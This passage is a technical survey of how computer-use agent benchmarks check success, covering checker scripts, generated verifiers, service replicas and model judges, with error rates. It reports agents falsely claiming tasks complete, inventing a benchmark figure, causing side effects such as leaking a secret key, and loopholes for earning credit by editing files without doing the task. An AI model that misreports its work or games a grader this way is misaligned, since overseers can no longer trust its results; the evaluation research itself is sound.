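The script checks the note task with two lookups, while the agent has to work through two apps. Verification is so much easier here partly because the script starts with information that neither the agent nor an ordinary judge has. The author prepared the phone, so a matching message at the end is very likely to be the agent's work. The author also chose the name, text and number, and decided which end state counts as success, so the script doesn't have to interpret the instruction. The script also reads the database directly, so it doesn't need to find the message on the screen.

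Preparing a checker script takes much longer than doing the task. Xie and colleagues report that writing and testing the check for one OSWorld task took about two hours on average, and setting up the starting state took another hour. People who had not seen the tasks before needed a median of 112 seconds to do one. By that comparison, writing the check took more than 60 times as long as performing the task once.

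However, the author only has to write the script once. People needed 47 minutes per attempt to label the OSReward recordings, so a script that takes two hours to write saves time over human labelling from the third attempt onwards. Writing one makes no sense for a task that a user will ask for only once.

The author also has to write the check before seeing most of the attempts. Let $S$ be the set of end states that satisfy the user and $A$ the set that the script accepts. The author wants $A = S$, and can miss in two ways:

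$$S \setminus A: \text{valid solutions rejected} \qquad\qquad A \setminus S: \text{failures accepted}$$

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses "outcome validity" to mean that an evaluation gives a positive result exactly when the agent succeeds at the task. It separates this from "task validity", which holds if an agent succeeds at the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

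A script can judge an outcome correctly even when the task can be completed without the skill it is meant to test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in a review of OSWorld that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and could avoid much of the clicking in another 30% by writing code. The scripts correctly pass these attempts because the user got the result, but the benchmark is then a weaker measure of how well the agent can operate a graphical interface.

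### Valid solutions that scripts reject

When Lù and colleagues compared the scripts with expert labels, the scripts had a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8%. For every 100 attempts that the experts counted as successes, the scripts passed 56 and rejected 44. They also passed about 11 attempts that the experts counted as failures. The scripts therefore rejected about four successes for every failure they passed, and the success rate measured by the scripts was about two-thirds of the rate measured by the experts.

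The experts worked mainly from recordings, though they could also consult the software and each page's underlying structure. Some of the 44 may therefore be attempts that looked successful but left the wrong hidden state, and the script would have been right to reject those.

But many of the rejections were plainly mistakes. In one example from Lù and colleagues, an agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland was Acadia National Park. The script accepted only "Acadia National Park", so it marked the attempt as a failure.

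If every agent lost the same share of its successes, the scripts would still rank agents correctly. On WebArena they did not:

| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts graded the runs, but four points lower when scripts did. Claude's score was 24 points lower under the scripts than under the experts, and Qwen's was four points lower. Style may be part of the reason, since an agent that usually answers in full sentences will fail exact matches more often than one that gives bare answers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which used the same data to test another judge, reports an average gap of 9.8 points between scripts and experts across the agents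 and three of the benchmarks.

The desktop benchmark had similar trouble. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how OSWorld's developers repaired it 15 months after its release. They had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before publishing them, but they later collected more than 300 problems, many from companies that were running agents on the benchmark. A team of around ten spent about two months fixing them. Even if the team worked on it only half-time, the repair would have taken about as many hours as building the benchmark, which took 1,800. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable rewards take more human effort than its members had imagined.

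Several of the problems involved instructions with more correct results than the author had thought of. One task was to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An empty line separated them, and an agent could reasonably change its spacing or leave it alone. Another task was to join two data files that each had a header row, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second header. Scripts also rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the author's but did the same thing.

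Authors had also marked some feasible tasks as infeasible. One user wanted a background that VS Code's built-in options could not produce. The author looked for a way to do it, found none, and wrote "infeasible" into the script as the right answer. Agents then found an extension that produced the background. This is the difficulty with absence claims again, since the author had only failed to find a method.

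Sometimes the author has chosen one reading of an unclear instruction. One task asks the agent to align the first textbox on three slides to the right, centre and left. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. Of Epoch AI's two reviewers, one considered the task hopelessly ambiguous and the other guessed the intended reading. In another task, the user asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script also requires the start and end times to be 12 p.m., though the user gave no times.

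The repairs did not remove all of these errors. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the repaired scripts still rejected 34 successes, roughly one in seven of the successes in that run.

### Failures that scripts accept

In the comparison by Lù and colleagues, experts judged about 16% of the attempts that passed the scripts to be failures. The share was zero on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, and 75% on AssistantBench, where agents search the live web. AssistantBench supplied only 33 tasks, however, so its figure may rest on a few attempts.

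A script accepts a failed attempt when it tests for less than the user asked for. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user complains that the cells are too big to click on. The script passes any attempt that lowers the zoom level. Epoch AI found that a click in the wrong place on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to 10%, too small to use, and the attempt would still pass. Setting both an upper and a lower limit would have fixed this, but the script's writer would have had to anticipate that an attempt could zoom out too far.

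Fixing a script that rejects correct answers can make it accept wrong ones. If the script for the national park accepts any answer that includes "Acadia National Park", it passes the full sentence, but also an answer that lists every park in New England. XLANG Lab loosened many of OSWorld's comparisons during the repairs, so that they ignore small visual differences between documents, allow a range of colours, and in some spreadsheet tasks accept both calculated values and values typed by hand. These changes let more valid solutions pass, but a script that accepts a typed number also passes a wrong solution when the user wants a formula that will update itself.

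Accepted failures are probably also harder to discover, because a company has good reason to complain when a script wrongly fails its agent but none when the script wrongly passes it. Most of the examples XLANG Lab gives of faulty verdicts are correct solutions that the scripts rejected. The audits by Dong and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues covered only attempts recorded as failures. Lù and colleagues had experts label every attempt, regardless of the script's verdict, so their study is better evidence of how often scripts accept failures, though it covers only web tasks and agents from early 2025.

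### Checks that stop working

A correct script can become wrong when the software changes. This mostly affects tasks on live websites, which make up about 10% of OSWorld. One task was to export results from an internet speed test site, which later removed the export button. Another is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. Its script looks for particular elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so Epoch AI expects a change to that structure to make the task unsolvable. A script like this also avoids the hard part of verifying that an answer is optimal, because it checks the page the agent reached and doesn't compare all the hotels in the city.

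Some facts, such as a paper's citation count, change even if the page does not. OSWorld's scripts fetch the current values of such facts during scoring, so the author has to write a small program that finds the answer instead of storing it.

Developers can avoid most of this by hosting their own copies of the sites, as WebArena does, but copies need upkeep too. *Web$hell* (2026), which tested agents on a revised version of WebArena, had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because they needed a collection of Wikipedia pages that could no longer be downloaded. The revised version scores each attempt by checking the agent's answer and recorded interactions against criteria written for the task.

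Epoch AI audited OSWorld after the repairs. One reviewer inspected every task and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, including faulty scripts, wrong stored answers and faulty instructions, a rate they consider normal for a benchmark. In one task that required calculating a value from a table, the stored answer was 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. They also object to the task in which Chrome opens funbrain.com at every launch. The user asks only "What should I do?", so an agent that replies with good advice has arguably done the task, but the script fails it because nothing on the computer has changed.

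About a tenth of the instructions have also changed since the repairs, so an agent's score can rise because XLANG Lab corrected a task. Epoch AI warns that this makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

### Checking tasks that take more than an hour

The tasks in the original OSWorld are short, and a checker can verify the final state of each with one or two comparisons. In *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One of the 108 tasks is to claim back travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, find the employee's details in an old report, respond to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

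A single pass-or-fail check on a task like this would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that made a single mistake at the end. The scripts therefore test an average of 27 checkpoints per task. All of them concern the end state, and the agent can satisfy them in any order, so it doesn't have to follow the author's route. If $c_j$ is 1 when checkpoint $j$ passes and 0 when it fails, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the two main scores are in essence

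$$\text{partial} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j c_j \qquad\qquad \text{complete} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

An attempt counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark. In the June results, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8%. On a later *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 77.7%.

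Small errors in the scripts can affect whether an attempt counts as complete much more than they affect its partial credit. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A flawless attempt would lose 1% of its partial credit on average, but would have only a 76% chance of counting as complete. Adding checkpoints makes a failed attempt less likely to pass by accident, because all its faults must go undetected. But a fault that no checkpoint covers will be missed however many checkpoints there are. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task in which the user wants the shortest walking route, but the script tests only whether the route passes through the right points. An agent that planned a driving route through the same points would get the credit.

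Some checkpoints in these longer tasks have no single correct value to compare with. An email has to suit the situation, for instance, and an edited image has to meet certain visual requirements. For these checkpoints, the scripts give a language model a list of yes-or-no questions. The developers test each prompt on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar, and use it only if the model consistently tells them apart. Model judgements account for 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score on any one task. So even developers who control the software and can read all of its data have not managed to check everything with code.

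*OSWorld 2.0* also changed how its developers test the scripts. A coding agent writes a first set of tests for the scoring rules. Two people then independently do the whole task and check that the rules match the instruction. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the developers read the recordings for unexpected solutions. They look for cases where a script rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work, including ways to earn credit by editing a file or the browser's storage without doing what the user asked. The original OSWorld also had people try each task, but the developers now search deliberately for loopholes before release. They also run all 31 websites themselves, which protects the scripts from redesigns and from sites that block automated visitors.

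Some of the tasks have separate checks for harmful side effects. One agent successfully uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-hosting site, but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Each check covers a particular kind of harm that somebody thought of, so an agent could do another kind of damage and still pass them all.

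When benchmark developers find that a script rejects acceptable work, they loosen the comparison or use a model to judge the work, if they can describe the range of acceptable results. If they can't, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task. That works for a benchmark, but users will still ask for things whose acceptable results nobody can list in advance.

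## Extending checker scripts to new and live software

The scripts that score OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena mostly run in software the benchmarks' developers control. If a user wants *Middlemarch* from a real bookshop, the obvious check is still to query the order table, but the shop controls that table and a checker script usually can't read it.

### What a script loses on a live service

A script outside the shop has no permission to read the table. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026), a method for generating training tasks together with their checks, rules out real websites for training because they require logins, limit how often a program may make requests, and have state that nobody can reproduce. *ClawBench* (Zhang et al.) gets round part of this problem by capturing the last request the browser sends, which needs no permission to read because it leaves from the user's own machine.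 The request shows what the agent asked for, but not whether the shop accepted the card or had the book in stock.

Even with permission, the script would need a record of the account from before the agent started. Without one, a script that checks for a paid order of *Middlemarch* would pass an agent that did nothing if the user had bought the same paperback last year. Sun and colleagues used such a record when they checked for extra video clips on a phone. On a shared account, the record may not be enough, because somebody else may place an order while the agent is working.

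Training also needs many attempts from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues compare 16 attempts at each task, using a pool of 2,000 virtual machines that return to a saved state after every attempt. Sixteen successful attempts at the real book order would leave the user with 16 copies. ClawBench prevents this by blocking the last request, but then there is no order for a script to find.

Software on the tester's own machine can also change. *OpenComputer*, which generates scripts for desktop programs, describes a case in which an agent used the photo editor darktable to import three images, give each a star rating and tag them all. The script looked for the tag in the database file library.db, but darktable kept its tag names in a different file. The query failed because the table was missing, and the script treated this as a missing tag. It marked four of the ten requirements as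 failed, although the agent had met all ten. If the script had reported an error instead, someone would have known to check it.

A stored answer can go out of date even when the program stays the same. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks who a company's chief executive is. The stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. A change to the site can also make a task unsolvable, as when the speed-test site removed its export button. *SeekJudge* cites *An Illusion of Progress?* on the heavy effort of keeping up with live services. That paper introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, and scores attempts with a model judge called WebJudge.

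Wan and colleagues also point out that every new application needs separate code to read its state, and conclude that developers should replace scripts with model judges. Other researchers have kept the scripts and tried to remove the human work.

### Letting a model write the checks

*OpenComputer* starts with the application rather than the task. For each of 33 desktop programs, a coding agent lists the kinds of state that a script might inspect and finds a way to read each one. A browser has a debugging channel, an office suite has a programming interface, and many programs keep their settings in databases. The agent then writes small commands, called endpoints, that read this state and return it in a fixed format. Each program has about 18 endpoints on average, so the check for a new task can often combine existing ones. If none of them covers the task, the agent adds one.

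The system tests each endpoint on the running program, but a test it invented may not resemble a real attempt. So a strong agent also carries out about 15 easy or medium tasks in each program. The script and a model judge both score the result on each requirement, and the system investigates where they disagree. It may then change the script, but not the task or the recorded end state. The script and the judge disagreed on 159 of 450 attempts, and the system traced 76 of those disagreements to errors in the scripts. It repaired 68 of the 76, most in a single round. On the 120 attempts that people had labelled, the repairs raised the scripts' agreement with those labels from about 85% to 94%.

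The judge that helped find these errors was less accurate than the scripts on those 120 attempts. A weaker verifier can still improve a stronger one if they make different mistakes and their disagreements can be settled somehow. In the darktable case, the judge could see the tag on the screen, and inspecting the databases then showed why the query had missed it. This method can't find errors that the script and the judge share.

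A checker script may also miss a requirement that is not on its list. In one task, the agent has to turn a piano piece into a quartet in the notation program MuseScore, with exact pitches for the viola and cello. *OpenComputer*'s example checks for this task count the instruments, the staccato marks and the notes, which must number at least 52. None compares pitches, so a cello part full of wrong notes would pass unless another check covers them. The human annotators also labelled attempts item by item, so their agreement with the scripts may not reveal a missing item.

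All of this requires a machine that the tester controls, with the program installed and its files open to inspection. Code can check many tasks on such a machine. *OpenComputer* has 1,000 tasks and left out only 17 others because code could not reliably check one of their requirements, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. But it also filters for tasks with state that a script can inspect, so users' own requests may include more requirements that code can't reliably check.

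Wang and colleagues test a new check against a finished solution instead of an agent's attempt. One coding agent builds the task's starting state, $s_{\text{start}}$, and a completed version, $s_{\text{done}}$. A second agent writes the check from the instruction, without access to the first agent's code, because an agent that does both jobs tends to test for its own construction steps. The check must then satisfy

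$$\tilde{r}(s_{\text{start}}) = 0, \qquad \tilde{r}(s_{\text{done}}) = 1$$

It must also avoid a list of shortcuts, such as giving credit just because a file exists. The two agents have up to five rounds to meet these conditions.

Running a script on only two states is a weak test of it. In the contract example, a script that only checks whether the old delivery date is gone returns 0 at the start and 1 at the end, but it would also accept a contract with the wrong new date or no date at all. Because the second agent can read the completed state, its check could also depend on an accidental feature of that one solution.

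Another filter catches some of these errors. Several models vote on each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts it while both the script and a model judge score the result. If the two average scores differ too much, the check goes back for repair. The filter removed about 4,400 tasks and left 32,112. It sensibly discards any task that Claude never completes, because the task may be impossible. The method therefore can't validate checks for tasks beyond the strongest agent available, and a developer training a better agent would particularly want those checks.

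Wang and colleagues judge their tasks and checks by how well agents perform after training on them. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and one with 397 billion rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. These gains suggest that the checks are right often enough to be useful, but they don't show how often the checks are wrong, because training can work despite some wrong verdicts. An audit against expert labels, like the one of SCALECUA's generated scripts, would measure the error rate more directly.

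### Checks written before any solution exists

A new request from a user comes with neither a completed version nor a set of attempts on which to test a check. *Veritas* deals with this case. A coding agent gets the task statement and the starting state, and writes a verifier for attempts that don't exist yet. It has three kinds of help:

- a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive
- a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airline service, for use when the verifier can read what the agent did and said
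- nine principles for writing checks, one of which is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

The system then tests the verifier and allows one repair if the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the unchanged starting state.

The table shows how well the generated verifiers agree with the benchmarks' own verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where zero means chance-level agreement. A missing verdict counts as a mistake. Both columns use GLM-5.2 and the same coding agent, but only one includes the three kinds of help.

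| Benchmark | What the verifier reads | With the help | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Conversation, database before and after | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Changed code, on which it runs tests | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | Files at the end | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Files at the end | 0.47 | 0.34 |

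None of these benchmarks involves operating software through a screen. The last two, where scores are lowest, are the better guide to new tasks because they were added after the design of *Veritas* was settled. *Veritas* also doesn't help every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding tool scored higher than *Veritas* on all three of these benchmarks where the two could be compared.

Most of the errors were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the generated verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of solutions the researchers had cut short or damaged so that they failed. But they accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. If only these reference solutions count as successes, balanced accuracy is about 68%.

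One of the airline tasks shows that a verifier can be too strict even with access to the whole database. A customer with silver membership wants a basic-economy flight with all the free bags she is allowed. The airline's policy allows her one, but the model writing the verifier has no access to the policy. Without the rule library, the model looked through existing bookings, found no bags on any basic-economy ticket, and wrote a check that required zero. With the library, it found that silver members get two bags in ordinary economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one. The database showed what earlier customers had booked, but the verifier also needed the rule for what this customer was entitled to.

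The benchmarks' own verifiers tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting attempts that should have failed. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official check accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail, though it rejected an agent that did nothing. On another 23, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The comparison in the table excludes both groups, so it doesn't penalise a generated verifier for correctly rejecting attempts that the official check accepts.

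### Replicas of live services

Wang and colleagues build replicas of web services that they can't inspect. Their coding agents wrote imitations of 94 web applications, including Gmail, Slack, Amazon and Salesforce, most of them 2,500 to 10,000 lines of code long. A training program can load any starting state into a replica, read its current state, reset it, and run many attempts in parallel without interference. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training another computer-use model on synthetic applications with the same controls.

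Checks are easy to write here because the replica returns a list of the fields that have changed since the start, and the script looks for the right entries. The list could also expose side effects, such as a second book in the order. However, Wang and colleagues' sample script looks only for expected changes. One of its tests gives credit if the content of a particular message has changed, whatever the new text is.

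The checks are simple partly because the replicas lack many of the features that hide state. They have no login, keep all their data in the session, and replace network requests with direct changes to that data. Because they send no final request to a server, an agent could not fail as one did in the DoorDash attempt, and so could not practice avoiding that error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their replicas also leave out connections to other services, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures.

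So training in a replica is useful only if what the agent learns carries over to the real service. After training on a mix of replicas and desktop programs, the smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena and the larger one from 54.0% to 56.0%. None of the WebArena sites was among the replicas, so the models may have learned something general about using websites. But WebArena's sites are also copies, and the improvements are small. If the larger model attempted all 812 tasks before and after training, and the two runs were independent, its 2-point gain would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

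Wang and colleagues also tested replica training on real desktop programs. They trained a model to imitate successful attempts from their pool of replicas and tested it on OSWorld-Verified. With the number of attempts fixed at 3,000, training on 80 replicas gave modestly better results than training on 10. Doubling the number of attempts helped considerably more. Practice in replicas of web applications therefore seems to help somewhat with other software. However, the successful attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model may have learned Claude's general habits more than anything about the applications.

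Skill does not always carry over even between sets of real programs. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model, had a published score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 5.7% of the tasks in *OpenComputer*. GPT-5.4's score fell much less, from 75.0% to 68.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but the size of GUI-OWL's drop suggests that a good score on one set of applications can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

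A more direct test would be to give the same model the same tasks in the imitation Gmail and in a real account, before and after training. Someone would then have to judge the attempts in the real account without the access that makes attempts in the imitation so easy to check.

### From a cost per task to a cost per application

These methods remove most of the work of writing a separate script for each task, and replace it with work on each application. Let $A$ be the cost of making an application inspectable, whether through endpoints or a replica, and $F$ the cost of generating one check. With $k$ tasks per application and $m$ attempts at each task, the preparation cost per attempt is

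$$\frac{A}{km} + \frac{F}{m}$$

It has become cheap to extend the reward to new tasks in a prepared application, but not to new applications. Wang and colleagues have about 290 tasks per application. If preparing an application cost 200 dollars and writing each task's check cost 50 cents (both invented prices), then with 16 attempts at each task, preparation would cost about 7 cents per attempt. For a one-off request in an unfamiliar program, with one task and one attempt ($k = m = 1$), it would cost 200.50 dollars.

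The reliability of the scripts now depends partly on the models that test them. A judge helps to decide which scripts need repair in *OpenComputer*, and a judge and a strong agent help to decide which tasks Wang and colleagues keep. If these models make the same error as the script, it can go undetected. *Veritas* doesn't use such models when it writes a check, but its verifiers reject a lot of correct work. Maintenance does get easier, since the procedure that repaired the darktable script can run again after the next update.

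None of this gives a script permission to read a bookshop's own order records. A script could log in to the live site as the user and read the order history, but it would have access only to what the user can see, and a redesign of the page could break it. A model that reads the same page may not need new code after the redesign.

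## Judges that see only the recorded attempt

A trajectory judge works from the recording alone, without logging in to the bookshop or reading its order table. It can therefore judge attempts at any task, even after the software has stopped running. If such a judge were accurate, checking would take much less work than performing, since one call to a model could check an attempt that took dozens of steps.

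### From one prompt to three stages

The simplest judge is a model given a single prompt. Sun and colleagues' prompt for OSReward contains the task instruction, the last five screenshots, and the text of all the agent's actions and reasoning. The model replies with a short explanation and a verdict. The prompt instructs it to ignore detours if the agent eventually completes the task, to fail an attempt if the agent can't get past a login wall, and to bear in mind that the agent's own account may be false.

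For the *Middlemarch* order, the last five screenshots probably include the confirmation page but may not include the page where the agent chose between paperback and hardback. A judge could look at every screenshot instead, but it might then overlook the one that matters. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of web tasks, takes this second approach, reading up to 30 screenshots by default along with the agent's final answer.

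WebJudge, which scores attempts on Online-Mind2Web, splits the work into three stages:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists the key requirements, such as the title, the paperback edition and the home address.
2. It rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It gives a verdict based on the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

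WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer, because the agent may have made it up. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, WebJudge agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge in the same setting.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted WebJudge for desktop tasks. This version writes a sentence about what changed between each screenshot and the next, then judges the attempt from those sentences. On 500 attempts, it agreed with experts 90.0% of the time, compared with 76.6% for ZeroGUI, a judge based on voting. The experts were double-checking the judges' verdicts, which may have raised both figures.

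Despite that gap, the F1 scores that Bu and colleagues report suggest that the stages made the judge stricter without making it much better at telling successes from failures. If the scores refer to successes, and both judges had the same attempts and labels, then about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. ZeroGUI accepted nearly all of these but rejected only about 70% of the failures. The adapted WebJudge rejected at least 95% of the failures but accepted only about two-thirds of the successes. Both judges would then have a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85%. Strictness is still useful for choosing training examples, since more than 80% of the attempts that the adapted WebJudge accepted were real successes, compared with about half for ZeroGUI.

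In *OS-Themis*, Li and colleagues divide the work further. One model call picks out milestones, such as entering the address. Another checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after that step, a third looks for requirements the first two missed, and a fourth gives the verdict. With the open model Qwen3-VL-235B in every role, this judge agreed with the benchmarks' scripts on 88.0% of 1,409 attempts. The same model agreed on 79.6% when given only the last two screenshots, so some of the gain may come from more evidence.

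More checking didn't always help. When Li and colleagues had the model check every step instead of a few milestones, agreement fell to 83.3%. They attribute this to many small successes hiding the one failure that decided the outcome. Requiring every milestone to pass was far worse. The judge then accepted only 5% of the successful attempts, because agents often make a mistake on the way and recover from it.

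### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for AI agents, published a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It first uses the instruction alone to write a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt against it, and the criteria tended to be ones the agent had already met.

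Early rubrics also included criteria that the user had not asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric deducted points for missing ticket information and links, and failed the attempt with 5 points out of 9. The revised rubric covers only what the user requested and passes the same attempt with 5 out of 6.

The verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, instead of one set for the whole task. It scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, to find claims the screenshots don't support. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass. In one case, a user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part,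 and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.

The result is two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. One agent had to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or report that there were no such flights. It earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that the flights existed, and 1 of 4 for the price, for a total of 10 out of 13, or 77%. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied, and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

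The outcome score is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The two scores often differ, for instance when a site blocks an agent that has done everything right. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, 63.5% of GPT-5's attempts reached the 80% pass mark for process, but only 39.9% passed on outcome.

To test the verifier, its developers released CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table compares outcome verdicts with these labels.

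| Judge and model | In-house set: failures accepted | In-house set: successes rejected | Browserbase set: failures accepted | Browserbase set: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

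*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* attributes the improvement to the verifier's design, but switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 also removed most of their false successes on the in-house set, while making them reject more real successes. The design does help when all three judges use the same model. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy is about 84%, compared with 73% for WebVoyager's judge and 68% for WebJudge. On the Browserbase set, it leads WebVoyager's judge by only about 3 points.

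The 1% figure is also likely to be optimistic, because it comes from the same attempts that shaped the verifier's design. The designer tried 32 versions over three weeks and measured them against the in-house labels for those attempts.

The Browserbase labels have a different problem, which is that they aren't independent of the verifier. Annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. The table uses their final labels. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected oversights, such as missing the cheaper Porsche still visible in the filtered results, but annotators could also have abandoned correct labels because the verifier's explanation sounded confident.

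The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators had originally labeled as successes, and its agreement with the original labels was a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.57 with each other. The claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other therefore depends on labels influenced by the verifier's own output.

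Even with the final labels, more than a third of the Browserbase attempts that the verifier accepted were failures, because only about one attempt in six had succeeded.

One person wrote the Universal Verifier's roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts in a few weeks, and the same code and prompts were then used for every task in these tests.

### Twenty-seven judges, one prompt

Sun and colleagues published the broadest test of trajectory judges, OSReward, in July 2026. They wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android phones, Ubuntu desktops and Windows desktops, and kept about 800 after other annotators checked them. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. Three people independently labelled each attempt after reviewing all its screenshots, actions and reasoning. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the attempt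 together and decided on the label. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

All 27 judges used the single prompt with five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 89.5%. The least accurate, a small open model called Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 69.4%. It accepted nearly every success but also more than half of the failures.

Most judges accepted failed attempts more often than they rejected successful ones. Across all judges, the ratio was three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks. One task required the agent to run the command "git status". The agent never ran it but described the task as complete, and several judges agreed. In another case, an agent recommended a documentary as recently popular, although the documentary's page dated it to 2017.

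Sun and colleagues claim that accepting incomplete tasks accounts for at least 48% of every judge's errors. But in their own results, GPT-5.2 accepted about 45 failures and rejected about 119 successes, which contradicts the claim. Leniency is therefore common but not universal, and a developer can choose a strict model. The drawback is that a strict judge can reject many successful attempts, as GPT-5.2 did with 27% of them.

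On the hard subset of 284 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% correctly, no better than always answering "fail". It accepted about 60 of the 86 successes and about 60 of the 198 failures, so about half of the attempts it accepted had failed. The judges averaged 52% accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B rejected only three of the failures (1.5%).

### Attempts that divided the annotators

These scores are low partly because of how Sun and colleagues chose the subset. Most of the candidates were attempts on which the three annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 labels and kept 284. They returned the others either because the disagreement didn't reflect real difficulty or to keep the intended mix of platforms and outcomes. By design, about 70% of the subset are failures, so a lenient judge's plain accuracy would fall even if it were no worse at recognising failures.

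People would also have done badly on these cases. When three annotators split two to one, at most two of them can match the final label, so an annotator picked at random is right at most 67% of the time, and only 33% if the reviewers side with the minority. A judge that was right on 70% of these attempts would do at least as well as one person working alone.

The same reasoning gives a rough human score for the whole set. The annotators agreed unanimously on 75% of the 1,128 attempts they labelled. A single annotator would have matched the final label about 92% of the time if the reviewers had always sided with the majority on the rest, and 83% if they had always sided with the minority. The rate might be a little higher on the final set, because the reviewers discarded 109 attempts with quality problems. The best judge's 89.7% is therefore probably close to what one careful person would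 achieve.

Human labels are uncertain in other collections too. An expert working on the Universal Verifier reviewed 30 attempts that annotators for Lù and colleagues had marked as successes, and considered eight of them failures. In one of these, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a picture of a phone screen. Some errors that researchers attribute to judges may come from the labels or from different ideas of what counts as success.

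### Text, screenshots and votes

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the recording to find out what the judges rely on. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The drop in accuracy was several times larger on web tasks, where the text includes what the agent typed. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

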